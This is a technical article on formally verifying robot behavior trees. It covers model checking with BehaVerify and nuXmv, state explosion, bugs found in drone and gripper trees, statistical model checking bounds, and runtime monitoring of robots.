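A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head positioned at one cell, and finitely many states. Each cell holds a symbol from a finite alphabet. A rule applies to one state and one symbol under the head. It gives the symbol to write in that cell, the next state and the direction in which the head moves by one cell. The following construction turns any such machine into a behavior tree:

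1. Number the n symbols from 0 to n − 1, with 0 for a blank cell, and read the tape as an integer in base n, with one digit per cell. The endless blank cells become leading zeros, which do not change the integer.
2. Store the tape integer, the position of the head and the machine's current state on the blackboard.
3. For each rule, make a subtree of three nodes. A sequence node first ticks a condition, which tests whether the machine is in the rule's state with the rule's symbol under the head. It then ticks an action, which writes the new symbol, changes the state and moves the head.
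4. Put all these subtrees under one fallback node.

Suppose there are ten symbols, so the tape is an ordinary decimal number. The tape is 273, the head is at the 7 and the machine is in a state called "carry". One of the rules for "carry" is to replace a 7 with an 8, move left and enter the state "finished". The condition for this rule finds the 7 by dividing 273 by 10, dropping the remainder and taking the last digit. The action adds 10 to the tape, which makes it 283, and moves the head to the 2.

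At most one rule applies to any state and symbol, so each tick of the tree carries out one step of the machine. A machine with five states and ten symbols has at most 50 rules, and its tree has at most 151 nodes. Each leaf does a little arithmetic per tick. The unlimited computational power comes from integers that can grow without limit and an interpreter that keeps ticking the tree.

A Turing machine stops when no rule applies. In the tree, every subtree then fails and the root returns failure. A program that could determine, for every tree of this kind, whether the root ever returns failure could also determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. So no method can always determine whether a tree of this kind satisfies even the simple safety property "the root never fails".

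A checker can still succeed on particular trees with unbounded variables, for example by proving that a counter never goes below zero. But any such checker must stop without an answer or run forever on some trees. Serbinowska and colleagues leave checking unbounded variables to future work.

### What a finite model leaves open

A finite tree can run forever. Each tick ends quickly if every leaf returns promptly, because control enters each node at most once per tick. But the interpreter can keep sending ticks, and for a patrol robot it should, because a patrol has no natural end. A checker can find the loops in these endless runs and test whether they satisfy a required property. A suitable property for the patrol is G F *gate*, which means that the robot visits the gate infinitely often.

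The bound also depends on representing each action only by the statuses it can return and the changes it can make to the variables, leaving out the code that does the work. The *BT Namespace Reference* in the BehaviorTree.CPP documentation states that an action class is free to override the function that executes a tick. A programmer can therefore put any C++ code in a leaf, including code that keeps a private count, queries a remote server or enters an endless loop that prevents the tick from finishing. The 51,200 combinations include none of this behavior, so they bound the model's states but not those of the running program.

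A conservative model reduces this risk. If it allows every status and variable change that the code could produce, any safety property proved for the model also holds for the code, whatever happens inside the leaf. However, such a model can raise false alarms. For example, if it lets "grasp" fail at any time, it may produce a violation that the real gripper would never cause. Someone also has to establish that the list of possible effects is complete, because the proof about the tree doesn't show this.

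In some cases a designer can include a leaf's contents in the model. In *On Behavior Trees and their Verification*, Serbinowska (2025) extends the approach to trees that use neural networks by translating the networks into the checker's language. One test in the dissertation covers a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system with five networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. This works because the network's calculation is fully specified, which is not the case for a leaf that calls an outside service.

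The environment needs a finite model too. The definition allows a new input at every step, so the world may change in the middle of a tick. If the model allows all inputs in any order, a battery can jump from empty to full without being near a charger. A property that holds in such a model is reliable, but many useful properties will fail in it. To exclude impossible histories, the designer adds variables for the environment and rules for how they change, such as a battery level with four values that rises only during charging. These variables multiply the number of states, in this example by up to four.

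Some of the rules have to allow more than one outcome. Serbinowska and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that treats a tree as part of a control system. In those earlier models, the tree's actions fully determine what happens in the environment, so the models can't represent wind pushing a drone off course. Serbinowska and colleagues' definition can give the drone several possible next positions. For a finite model, the designer still has to replace the drone's continuous position with a finite set of positions, such as the cells of a grid.

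Time raises a similar difficulty. A designer can model a 30-second limit in a tree that receives ten ticks a second by adding a counter with about 300 values, but this multiplies the nominal bound on the number of states by about 300. *BT2Automata* (Matheu, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) instead translates behavior trees into timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. A clock can take infinitely many values, but a standard method groups them into finitely many classes that a checker can explore.

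### What common libraries let a blackboard hold

The finite-state proof assumes a fixed set of nodes and a finite set of blackboard contents. Three widely used libraries differ in how closely they match these assumptions.

| Library | What an entry can hold | Numbers | How entries arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorTree.CPP | a value of any C++ type | 64-bit floating point in its scripts | writing to a missing key creates an entry |
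| py-trees | any Python object | integers without a fixed maximum | program code registers keys |
| Unreal Engine | a value of a declared key type | 32-bit integers, among other types | the designer lists entries in a blackboard asset |

Nodes in BehaviorTree.CPP exchange data through declared inputs and outputs called ports. According to a tutorial in the ROS documentation, each node has a fixed number of ports with fixed types. But the library's source code on the ROS site shows that the blackboard accepts new entries while the program runs, so a check that covers only the ports can miss a variable that an action creates in its own code.

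Numbers in its scripts can take only finitely many values, because the ROS copy of the source converts them to 64-bit floating point. There are at most 2^64 such values, which is far too many to list. The format cannot represent every whole number above 2^53, so a counter that adds 1 each time stops growing at 2^53.

Python's integers can grow until the computer runs out of memory, so py-trees comes closest to the unbounded case. Its *Blackboards* documentation also shows how to store objects with fields of their own. But a tree that uses an unbounded type can still have finitely many reachable states. One example on that page counts noodles from 3, adding one per tick, and the action succeeds once the count exceeds 5. The next tick restarts the count, so it never goes above 6. A designer can see this limit in a few lines of code, but the Turing machine construction implies that no program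 can find such limits in every case.

According to the same documentation, py-trees can insert and remove subtrees during a run. The set V is then no longer fixed, and the translation applies only if the designer can list every tree that may result. A newer feature, described in py-trees' *Ports (Experimental)*, adds declared inputs and outputs to nodes, but declaring that a port holds an integer does not bound the integer's size.

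The game engine Unreal is the most restrictive of the three. Each blackboard entry has a name and a key type, according to *Blackboard Documentation*, a post on Unreal's forum. Epic Games' *UBlackboardKeyType* reference lists 14 types, including Boolean values, strings, vectors and objects. An object entry named "Enemy" refers to a character in the game whose health and position are stored elsewhere, so a model that records only which enemy the entry refers to omits both.

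Epic Games' *UBlackboardKeyType_Int* reference specifies that integers in Unreal's blackboard have 32 bits, and the largest is 2,147,483,647. If x were stored in such an entry, the hailstone tree would have a nominal bound of about 22 trillion states. It would also stop following the mathematical rule for starting numbers whose sequences exceed the maximum. The smallest is 113,383, whose sequence reaches 2,482,111,348. A proof about unbounded integers would not cover what the game does when a number is too large to store.

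A useful check usually requires much smaller sets of values than any of these types provides. A battery reading might become "low", "medium" or "full", and a retry counter might stop at 3. The deployed code has to enforce the same limits. If the model stops the counter at 3 but the code keeps adding to it, the robot can enter states that the checker never examined.

Other software can also change the variables. Ghzouli and colleagues found that in the robotics libraries they analyzed, the tree and the rest of the system read and update the blackboard asynchronously. A camera program may therefore replace an object's location between a condition testing it and an action using it in the same tick. The definition of stateful trees can represent this because it lets variables change at almost any step, but the designer has to include those outside changes in the model.

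## Model checking a tree before it runs

Once the variables are finite, a designer can run a model checker on the tree. BehaVerify, an open-source tool from Vanderbilt University, translates a behavior tree, its blackboard and its environment into a model for nuXmv. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) presented the first version, and a second paper with the same title (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the first packaged release.

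### One check from start to finish

The 2026 paper works through the example of a "drunken drone" on a 20-by-20 grid. The drone moves in arbitrary directions until it happens to reach its goal, then gets a new one.

```
Drone: fallback
├── GoalSeq: sequence
│   ├── NeedNew: is the drone at its goal?             (condition)
│   └── NewGoal: request a new goal, return running    (action)
└── NextAct: choose north, south, east or west         (action)
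```

The user describes everything in one text file, which declares six variables and their ranges. Two are on the blackboard: the chosen direction, which may be "none", and a flag that requests a new goal. The other four belong to the environment and hold the coordinates of the drone and the goal, each from 0 to 19.

The file also contains rules for how the environment changes between ticks. If the chosen direction is north, the drone's y-coordinate rises by 1 unless it is already 19. If the flag is set, the goal can move to any cell of the grid. The checker explores all 400 possibilities instead of picking one at random, just as it explores all four directions that NextAct may choose.

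The last input is the property to check, which here is that the drone always eventually reaches its goal, written G F (drone at goal) in linear temporal logic. BehaVerify checks the file for errors, such as a value of the wrong type, and writes the nuXmv model. nuXmv then finds that the property is false. A counterexample might show the drone alternating between moving north and south forever, never reaching the goal. BehaVerify can draw such a run as one picture of the tree per tick, with each node labelled with the status it returned.

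The tool also accepts computation tree logic, or CTL, which can distinguish what happens on every run from what happens on at least one. The CTL property AG EF (drone at goal) means that from every reachable state, some continuation leads to the goal. nuXmv verifies that this property holds, since the drone can always choose the right direction. The proof rules out any reachable state from which the drone could never reach its goal, but it doesn't show that the drone will get there. LTL can't express the property, because it describes each run separately.

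The six variables have 20⁴ × 5 × 2 = 1.6 million combinations. nuXmv stores a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-no questions about the variables, and computes the successors of all the states in the set together rather than one at a time.

This method requires variables with finite ranges. The 2026 release also accepts unbounded integers and real numbers, but the user must then run different nuXmv commands, which work with arithmetic formulas and do not support CTL. The proof about Turing machines still applies, so these commands cannot decide every case. All the results in the 2026 paper come from models with bounded variables.

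### Computing a whole tick at once

In the hailstone tree, a single tick went through eight combinations of active node, statuses and x. A model at that level of detail has very long runs, since a tree with 100 nodes can need more than 100 transitions per tick. BehaVerify avoids this with a technique called fastforwarding, which treats each tick as one transition. In the drone example, two ticks take 15 transitions in a model with one step per node visit and two transitions in the fastforwarded model.

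This is possible because a tick contains no loops. Each node runs at most once, in an order fixed by the tree, so a formula can give its status. Serbinowska and colleagues explain the method in their 2024 paper with equations for a three-node tree. For the three nodes under GoalSeq, the equations are as follows:

```
active(GoalSeq) = true
active(NeedNew) = active(GoalSeq)
active(NewGoal) = active(GoalSeq) and status(NeedNew) = success

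status(NeedNew) = invalid   if NeedNew is not active
                  success   if it is active and the drone is at its goal
                  failure   otherwise
status(NewGoal) = running   if NewGoal is active
                  invalid   otherwise
status(GoalSeq) = status(NeedNew)   if NeedNew did not succeed
                  status(NewGoal)   otherwise
```

GoalSeq is always active because it is the leftmost child of the root. Substituting each equation into the next shows that GoalSeq returns running if the drone is at its goal and failure otherwise. The model therefore doesn't need to store which node is active or what any node has returned.

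For the hailstone tree with ten possible values of x, this reduces the nominal bound from 51,200 states to ten. If x starts at 6, the tree reaches three states, one for each value that x has between ticks, instead of 22.

Long chains of equations can slow nuXmv down. In a sequence, the third child's activity depends on the second child's status, which depends on the first child's. Serbinowska and Johnson got their best times by adding intermediate variables that help nuXmv work through the chain.

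A variable may also change in the middle of a tick. BehaVerify handles this with numbered copies called stages. Stage 0 is the value at the start of the tick, and each node that can change the variable adds another stage. If a node does not run, its stage copies the previous one. In the hailstone tree, x has three stages:

| Stage of x | Definition | Tick starting at 6 | Tick starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
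| 0 | value at the start of the tick | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | half of stage 0 if the halving action runs, otherwise stage 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 × stage 1 + 1 if the other action runs, otherwise stage 1 | 3 | 10 |

The model stores only stage 0 and computes stages 1 and 2 from it, so three stages with ten values each do not require 1,000 combinations. The model needs an extra variable only when a node can choose between several values. Properties can refer to any stage, so a user can forbid a dangerous value even if a later node in the same tick would overwrite it.

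Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues point out that compilers and checkers for ordinary programs already use similar numbered copies. They also argue that fastforwarding loses nothing, because a tick is the basic step in their definition of how a tree runs. In their tests, checking the fastforwarded and step-by-step models produced the same results whenever the step-by-step check finished.

The tool assumes that the environment changes only between ticks and that every node returns immediately. The check therefore misses blackboard changes that other software makes during a tick, unless the designer adds a leaf to the model that can make the same changes.

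### How far the checks scale

Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues measured the effect of fastforwarding by running BehaVerify with and without it on a family of trees of increasing size, with a five-minute limit on each check.

| Nodes | CTL, fastforwarded | CTL, step by step | LTL, fastforwarded | LTL, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | timed out |
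| 519 | 0.24 s | timed out | 13.62 s | timed out |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | timed out | 153.65 s | timed out |

With 263 nodes, the step-by-step model has about 74,000 reachable states and the fastforwarded model about 765.

In the 2024 paper, Serbinowska and colleagues checked the largest tree, which had 20,000 nodes, in 32.32 seconds. They ran the same series of tests on MoVe4BT, a tool that translates trees into a language for communicating processes, and it timed out on trees of 250 nodes or more. That comparison could not show whether fastforwarding or some other difference between the tools was responsible for the gap. In the 2026 tests, the gap between BehaVerify's two encodings was about as large as the gap between BehaVerify and MoVe4BT, so the encoding probably explains much of BehaVerify's advantage.

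These times exclude generating the model, but that makes little difference in the 2026 tests, where translation took about three seconds for the largest tree and less than one second for the others. A bigger limitation is that the test trees are artificial and repeat a simple pattern. The 20,000-node tree has only 19,996 reachable states, about one per node. BehaVerify's developers also ran all the comparisons themselves.

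### State explosion

A few variables can produce far more states than thousands of nodes. In another test from the 2024 paper, a robot has to reach goals on a grid. On a 30-by-30 grid, the robot and the goal can each be in any of 900 cells, which gives 810,000 pairs of positions. A goal counter with four values raises this to 3.24 million combinations. That agrees with the reported figure of about 2²² reachable states and is roughly 160 times the number for the 20,000-node tree.

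State explosion is the rapid growth in the number of combinations with each new variable or wider range. Doubling the length and width of the grid would multiply the number of pairs of positions by 16. Adding a second robot to the 30-by-30 grid would multiply the total number of combinations by 900, to about 2.9 billion.

Much of the growth comes from things the tree does not control. Serbinowska and colleagues also modelled a drone whose target can hide behind a tree. In a model like this, the checker has to cover the target's possible movements as well as the drone's, even though no node controls where the target goes.

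Serbinowska and Johnson measured the effect of larger ranges on a tree that controls BlueROV, an underwater robot. They kept the tree the same and gave its blackboard variables three different sets of ranges. These are the times for checking the response to an obstacle warning:

| Ranges of the variables | Model that steps from leaf to leaf | Model that computes a tick at once |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 0.54 s | 0.17 s |
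| Small | 39.34 s | 0.39 s |
| Full | 323.00 s | 1.10 s |

The better encoding greatly reduces the cost of the larger ranges, but its time still rises more than sixfold.

Extra nodes also slow model checking, because they lengthen the formulas. The LTL check of the 2,055-node tree took 153.65 seconds, although that tree has only about 6,100 reachable states. Doubling the number of nodes in those tests made the LTL check take a little more than three times as long. Part of that increase comes from a counter in the benchmark whose range grows with the number of leaves.

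State counts predict running time only roughly, because a large set of states can have a smaller decision diagram than a small set. When Serbinowska and Johnson tested models based on another tool's encoding, the running time jumped at certain tree sizes, including the tree with 19 safety checks, and the jumps came at the same sizes in three repeated runs. They suspect that the decision diagrams are inefficient for certain numbers of variables.

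### What checks of robot trees found

BlueROV's tree responds to five warnings by starting tasks that bring the robot to the surface. Serbinowska and Johnson checked two properties for each warning. The first requires the surfacing task assigned to that warning to run in the same tick, and it held only for the low-battery warning. The second accepts any surfacing task, and it held for every warning except "home reached". So in the counterexamples for the emergency-stop, obstacle and sensor warnings, a different surfacing task ran. If all the tasks bring the robot up safely, those violations are harmless.

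*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) translates trees into Fiacre, a formal language for systems with timing, and the same formal model can run on the robot. One of its examples is a drone whose tree has more than 30 nodes. In their 2026 paper, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues recreated this tree and the drone's three-dimensional surroundings in BehaVerify. Their first check, that the drone stays within its height limits, took 86.87 seconds. Ingrand's tool, BT2Fiacre, did not finish the corresponding check within five minutes.

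They then checked that the drone lands whenever its battery is critical, and nuXmv found a run in which it does not. In that run, the battery becomes low, so the tree starts to navigate. The battery then becomes critical, but a memory node resumes the navigation and skips the battery checks to its left, so the landing action never receives a tick. The bread-search tree has the same weakness when somebody takes the loaf.

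It is less certain that Ingrand's original tree has this bug, because the recreated tree is only a close equivalent. BehaVerify follows the rules of py-trees, while BT2Fiacre follows those of BehaviorTree.CPP, which treats memory differently. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues attribute the flaw to the tree itself and expect that BT2Fiacre could find it with enough computing resources, but they did not confirm this.

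Rewriting the tree to store its memory on the blackboard and react afresh on each tick cut the number of reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000, and the time for the height check from 86.87 seconds to 0.48. Designers can sometimes make a tree much faster to check without simplifying the model of its surroundings.

Two smaller examples come from BT2BIP, a tool that translates trees into BIP, a component-based modelling language. One is a Mars rover that is supposed to hibernate in a storm. BehaVerify and BT2BIP both found that it may fail to do so because its response to low power takes priority. The other is a train controller. Both tools found that it can violate its safety property because it never resets one of its variables.

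BehaVerify can also generate Python code that runs a tree through py-trees and ROS. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues report that they have used such code on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. However, the 2026 paper contains no experiment on a physical robot, so it does not measure how often a checked tree behaves as its model predicts.

### Other ways to check a tree

The available tools differ in the properties they accept and in how they model parallel nodes. This comparison comes from BehaVerify's developers.

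| Tool | LTL | CTL | Variables in properties | Children running at the same time | Time limits in properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehaVerify | yes | yes | yes | no | with a tick counter |
| MoVe4BT | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| BT2Fiacre | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BT2BIP | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

How a tool handles parallel nodes affects which errors it can find. If two children run at the same time, either may write first to a shared blackboard entry. BehaVerify ticks them from left to right, as py-trees does, so it never examines the opposite order. This is correct for a robot that uses py-trees, but it could miss an error in a robot that uses a different library.

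In *A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic*, Biggar and Zamani (2020) instead write the tree itself as an LTL formula and check whether it satisfies the required property, which is also an LTL formula. They prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning it never approves a tree that violates the property. Designers can verify a changed subtree separately, as with the reactive plans discussed earlier. The framework supports only Boolean variables, so a designer has to break a quantity such as a battery level into yes-no propositions.

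*Verification of Behavior Trees using Linear Constrained Horn Clauses* (Henn, Völker and colleagues, 2022) presents ArcadeBT, which uses logical rules with arithmetic conditions. A typical rule would be "if the robot can reach this state and the battery is above 20, it can reach that state". A solver then tries to show that no chain of rules leads to a forbidden state. One rule can cover a whole range of numbers, so the approach does not depend on listing every value. However, the published tests use small trees, with up to 18 nodes according to Serbinowska and colleagues.

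*Translating Behavior Trees to Petri Nets for Model Checking* (2025) converts trees into Petri nets, a format designed for processes that run side by side. A Petri net consists of transitions and places that hold tokens. A transition can fire when its input places hold enough tokens, and firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. Several places can hold tokens at once, so a net can represent several active children directly. A model checker explores the possible arrangements of tokens, much as nuXmv explores the values of variables. *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (2026) also uses Petri nets, representing the nodes of a tree as places and using tokens to track progress through a task.

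Designers can also prove properties without exploring the states. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) expresses trees in Event-B, a mathematical modelling language, and proves invariants, which are conditions that hold in every reachable state. Such an inductive proof shows that the condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, so the proof can cover infinitely many states. People may have to supply parts of the proof.

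Magazino, a logistics robotics company, has used automated planning to look for errors in its behavior trees. An action in these trees can depend on data that an earlier action should have provided, and running it without the data usually stops the robot. Unified Planning's *Behavior Tree Testing for Logistic Automation* describes how a planner searches for a run in which this happens. The planner's goal is to reach this failure, so every plan it finds is a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

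### Using the automaton to find a controller

A checker can also search for a run that satisfies a property. Matheu and colleagues use this in BT2Automata, which translates behavior trees to timed automata. The trees describe a task instead of controlling the robot. Each leaf is a condition to satisfy, such as "reach A within T time units", and the software has to find movements that satisfy the whole tree.

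The translation gives a tree of sequence and fallback nodes one state per leaf, plus one for success and one for failure, not counting any states needed for the timing formulas in the leaves. The bread-search tree has three leaves, so its machine has five states, the same five as the machine built by hand. This match depends on sequences having memory, which means that a sequence moves on when a child succeeds and does not test that child again. The translation therefore fits the bread-search tree but not the ball-carrying robot's tree, which has to detect when an earlier condition has failed.

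Parallel nodes need more states because the automaton must count successes and failures. A parallel node that succeeds after M successes and fails after K failures needs M × K + 2 states, which is at most 32 with ten children. Matheu and colleagues replace these states with two counters in the diagram, which makes it easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

Timing conditions can require more computation to check than the tree itself. If a leaf requires one condition to hold until another becomes true between times a and b, the standard translation grows exponentially with a/(b − a), rounded up. This value is 10 for a window from 10 to 11 seconds, but 0 for a window from 0 to 11 seconds. A late, narrow window therefore produces a much larger translation than a simple deadline. Matheu and colleagues cite newer translations that grow only linearly with this value.

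In the first example, a robot on a grid must reach A, recharge if its battery is at 80% or less, and then reach B, with a time limit on each trip. Each move uses 1% of the battery. Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, searches for a run that ends in the tree's success state, and that run is the robot's route. The robot goes directly from A to B if it starts with a full battery, but visits the charger in between if it starts with 75%. The route is guaranteed to work as long as the real robot moves and uses power as the model assumes.

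The second example from Matheu and colleagues uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A simulated robot arm has to reach a cube, grasp it and move it to a target. The tree puts these steps in order, and the reward measures how well the arm satisfies the current one. After three million training steps, which took less than three hours on a desktop computer, the arm succeeded in all 100 test trials. These trials do not prove that the learned controller always works, since it could still fail from a starting position outside the test. The researchers also did not train an arm without the tree, so the experiment does not show how much the tree helped.

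### Who writes the model and the properties

Most of the human work in these checks is deciding what to model and what to require. BehaVerify supplies the rules for sequence, fallback and other control nodes, and the user describes what each leaf can do, how the environment can change and which properties to check.

The 2022 version of BehaVerify extracted the structure of an existing py-trees program, but users still had to model any leaves they had programmed themselves. In the current version, the user writes the model first and BehaVerify generates the Python code from it, which leaves fewer chances for the two to differ. The programmer still has to connect the generated code to the real robot, for example by writing the function that sends a chosen direction to the motors, and nuXmv does not check that function.

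Writing properties also takes judgment. Ingrand's original properties did not cover the drone's battery, so BT2Fiacre did not check for the landing bug. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues found the bug because they wrote a property about it. The Mars rover's designer may have been right to let low power override hibernation, in which case the fault is in the property rather than the tree. Magazino's data errors are easier to specify because no action in any task should run without the data it needs.

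The environment model needs the same care. The landing bug appears only if the battery can go from low to critical while the drone is navigating. If a designer had assumed the battery level stays constant during a flight, nuXmv would never have examined any run where this happens.

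## Checking a tree together with the robot it controls

A correct tree can still control a robot badly. Suppose a robot must drive to its charging station whenever its battery falls below 30%. On every tick, its tree tests the condition "Battery level above 30%" and sends the robot to the charger if the test fails. But the code that implements the condition mistakenly returns success down to 20%. A model checker that takes the condition's name as its definition will approve the tree, but the real robot will keep working at 25%.

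In *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021) planted this bug in a simulated robot to see whether they could detect it. Other faults outside the tree include skills that finish too late, sensors that report wrong values, and components that work alone but fail together. Researchers have responded by running the verified model itself on the robot, by adding the robot's other software to the model, by monitoring the robot as it works, and by modelling the calculation inside a leaf.

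### Running the verified model on the robot

Usually one program checks the tree and another executes it, and the two may follow different rules. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* avoids this by using nearly the same model for both. Ingrand's tool BT2Fiacre turns each node into a small state machine in Fiacre. A parent ticks a child by writing its own name in the child's "caller" field, and the child finishes by recording its status and clearing the field. The Tina analysis programs list the model's reachable states and check its properties. The Hippo execution engine then runs the model on the robot, replacing a library such as BehaviorTree.CPP.

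The two versions differ only in their leaves. In Tina's version, a leaf may on any tick return any status its type allows. In Hippo's version, each leaf calls a C or C++ function and returns its result. The function can only return statuses that Tina's version already allows, so Ingrand concludes that whatever Tina proves also holds on the robot. The argument covers which actions the tree starts and in what order, but not what those actions do.

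Ingrand's main example is a 38-node tree that makes a drone search an area with its camera, which BehaVerify's developers later recreated. Tina took 76 minutes to list the roughly 49 million states on a computer with 256 GB of memory. It proved, among other properties, that a variable called the flight level never exceeds 3. The tree doubles this number to get the height of each survey waypoint in metres, so it never sends the drone above 6 metres during the survey. The proof covers only the commanded height, so the drone can still fly higher if the code behind "go to waypoint" overshoots.

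In a variant of the model where every node takes one unit of time, Tina proved that the landing action receives a tick within two units of a critical battery reading. This bound counts steps through the tree and excludes any delay in the code that reads the battery.

Ingrand's properties cover the battery but miss the landing bug that nuXmv found in the recreated tree. They apply only when the node that measures the battery has just finished. While the drone flies to its charging station, a memory node skips the measurement, so they don't apply. The Fiacre code that Ingrand prints for the memory node stores the node's position between ticks, which suggests that the original tree has the bug too.

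Another weakness is that the untimed landing property is printed as G (critical reading) → F (landing), but the intended meaning needs G (critical reading → F (landing)). On the usual reading of the operators, the printed formula is true of any run with even one moment without a critical reading. The reported times fit this explanation, since Tina took 0.001 seconds to check the untimed formula and 49 seconds to check the timed one, which does cover every reading.

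Ingrand also ran the drone's tree in Hippo with random battery and localization faults, and reports that the drone landed as intended. Another test used a tree from Nav2, the ROS 2 navigation software. Tina listed the tree's 172 million states in about 96 minutes, and Hippo ran it with simulated ROS 2 actions. Nav2 adds its own node types, such as a recovery node that runs a repair action when its main action fails and then retries the main action. Ingrand wrote properties for this node and proved them on a small tree, so the method can test the interpreter's rules as well as the plan.

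BT2Fiacre may contain bugs, as Ingrand acknowledges. The method also makes assumptions about the C and C++ functions that Tina does not check. A condition's function has to return quickly, or it holds up the whole tick. The function that halts an action has to stop the robot, and every status the functions return has to be true. Tina would not detect the wrong number in the battery condition, because it allows "success" as a result at any time.

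### Adding the rest of the robot's software

AS2FM, a tool from Bosch Research and the French research organization CEA, includes more of the robot in the model. Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) designed it for ROS 2 systems, in which many programs run in parallel and exchange messages. The tool reads the tree from the same XML file that BehaviorTree.CPP uses. The user describes the leaf nodes, the ROS 2 programs they call and the environment as state machines in SCXML, an XML format. AS2FM translates all of this into JANI, a standard format for models with probabilities.

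Each kind of message has its own two-state machine, which records whether a message is waiting. Sending and receiving are therefore separate steps, and other parts of the system can act between them. A model of the tree alone has no such gaps, so it cannot reveal a fault that occurs only when a message arrives at a bad moment.

This kind of model can be checked exhaustively for some systems. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) describes an exhaustive check of a group of robots, though the system has no behavior tree. The model predicted collisions and congestion under some settings, and both occurred when the researchers ran the ROS 2 code with the same settings. Larger models can be too big to check exhaustively. *Statistical Model Checking of Complex Robotic Systems* reports that ordinary Uppaal could not handle the navigation software of a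 real drone, so the researchers used a version that samples runs instead. AS2FM also samples runs, using a checker called SMC Storm.

Henkel and colleagues tested AS2FM on an assembly robot that moves a block. Their model has 14 state machines, and the block falls from the gripper in half of the runs. They checked whether the robot either completes the move or, if the move aborts, starts a recovery within a time limit. Using SMC Storm, they estimated that this property holds with probability 0.499.

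The cause was a memory node, which checked for a fallen block only once, before the move started. Replacing it with "ReactiveSequence", BehaviorTree.CPP's sequence node without memory, raised the estimate to 1. Henkel and colleagues report that checking a tree this way takes less than a second on consumer hardware.

The figure of 0.499 shows that the original tree failed to recover from practically every fall, since the researchers set the chance of a fall at 50%. Because they chose that chance, the figure does not predict how often a real robot would fail.

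### What a sampled result guarantees

A statistical model checker runs the model many times, draws each random event according to its probability, and counts the runs that satisfy the property. The share of successful runs estimates the true probability that the property holds. The remaining problem is deciding how many runs are enough.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, review methods for this. One of the simplest is a bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Then a sufficient number of runs k is

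k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Henkel and colleagues used a confidence of 95% and a maximum error of 0.01, so δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The numerator is ln 40, or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0002, which gives 18,445 runs. If somebody repeated the procedure many times, at least 95% of the estimates would be within 0.01 of the true probability.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a model with a trillion states needs no more runs than one with a hundred, although each run may take longer. Greater precision does require many more runs, and halving the error to 0.005 raises the number to 73,778.

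Other methods need fewer runs for the same guarantee, and Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval. They found that many tools use methods that are wrong more often than their stated confidence allows. For example, the textbook Wald interval shrinks to zero width if every sampled run succeeds, as though failure were impossible. *Towards Verifying Robotic Systems Using Statistical Model Checking in STORM* (2025) introduces SMC Storm, which lets users choose among several methods to trade accuracy against running time.

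Even a sound method gives a weaker result than an exhaustive check. If all 18,445 runs succeed, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends from 0.9998 to 1, so the system could still fail once in 5,000 attempts. At that rate, a robot that performs the task 100 times a day would fail about once every 50 days. A fault that occurs in one run in 100,000 has an 83% chance of appearing in none of the 18,445 runs. An exhaustive checker that finishes will find any failure the model allows, however rare. The estimate of 1 for the repaired gripper tree is therefore strong evidence but not a proof.

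Sampling also requires a probability for every random event, while an exhaustive check needs only a list of what can happen. Designers often know that a grasp can fail but not how often.

AS2FM's advantage is speed on large models. Henkel and colleagues compared it with BehaVerify on the robot that has to reach goals on a grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to about 110 squares wide. AS2FM was faster on larger ones, and its running time grew in proportion to the width. Because AS2FM estimates results that BehaVerify proves, the comparison shows the speed a designer gains on large grids by accepting a weaker answer.

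AS2FM requires the user to write a state machine for each leaf node. It does not compare these machines with the C++ code on the robot. In the gripper example, the real robot also needs a sensor that detects when the block has fallen. If that sensor fails more often than it does in the model, the robot can leave the block on the floor even with the repaired tree.

### Monitoring the robot as it works

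A runtime monitor checks what the real software does, so it does not need a model of the leaves. In the system that Colledanchise and colleagues built, the tree, its skills, and components such as the battery reader exchange messages, and a monitor receives a copy of each message it needs. In the battery example, those messages contain the level that the battery reader reports and the destinations that the skills send to the navigation system.

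Their first requirement is that the reported battery level never falls below 20%. A monitor can detect a violation as soon as it receives a lower reading. The other requirement is that the robot eventually heads for the charger after its battery falls to 30%. This is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate, so the researchers required the command to go to the charger to follow within a set number of ticks. The monitor starts a countdown when it receives the low reading and reports an error if the countdown reaches zero before the command is given.

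They ran three experiments, each with a deliberate fault.

| Robot | Fault | What the monitor detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | the researchers set the battery level to 10% | a level below 20% |
| Simulated | the battery condition returns success down to 20% | no timely command to go to the charger |
| R1, a humanoid robot on wheels | a person with a joypad keeps driving the robot away from the charger | a level below 20% |

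The monitor caught the faulty condition by comparing the battery reader's messages with the commands to the navigation system, without access to the condition's code. The joypad experiment involves an event that a designer would probably leave out of a model. But these demonstrations use known faults and do not measure how many unexpected faults a monitor would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

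The monitors only report violations. When R1's battery reached 19%, the monitor entered its error state and the tree kept running as before. The monitors also depend on the components that supply their data. If a broken battery reader keeps reporting 80%, the monitor will report no error while the battery drains.

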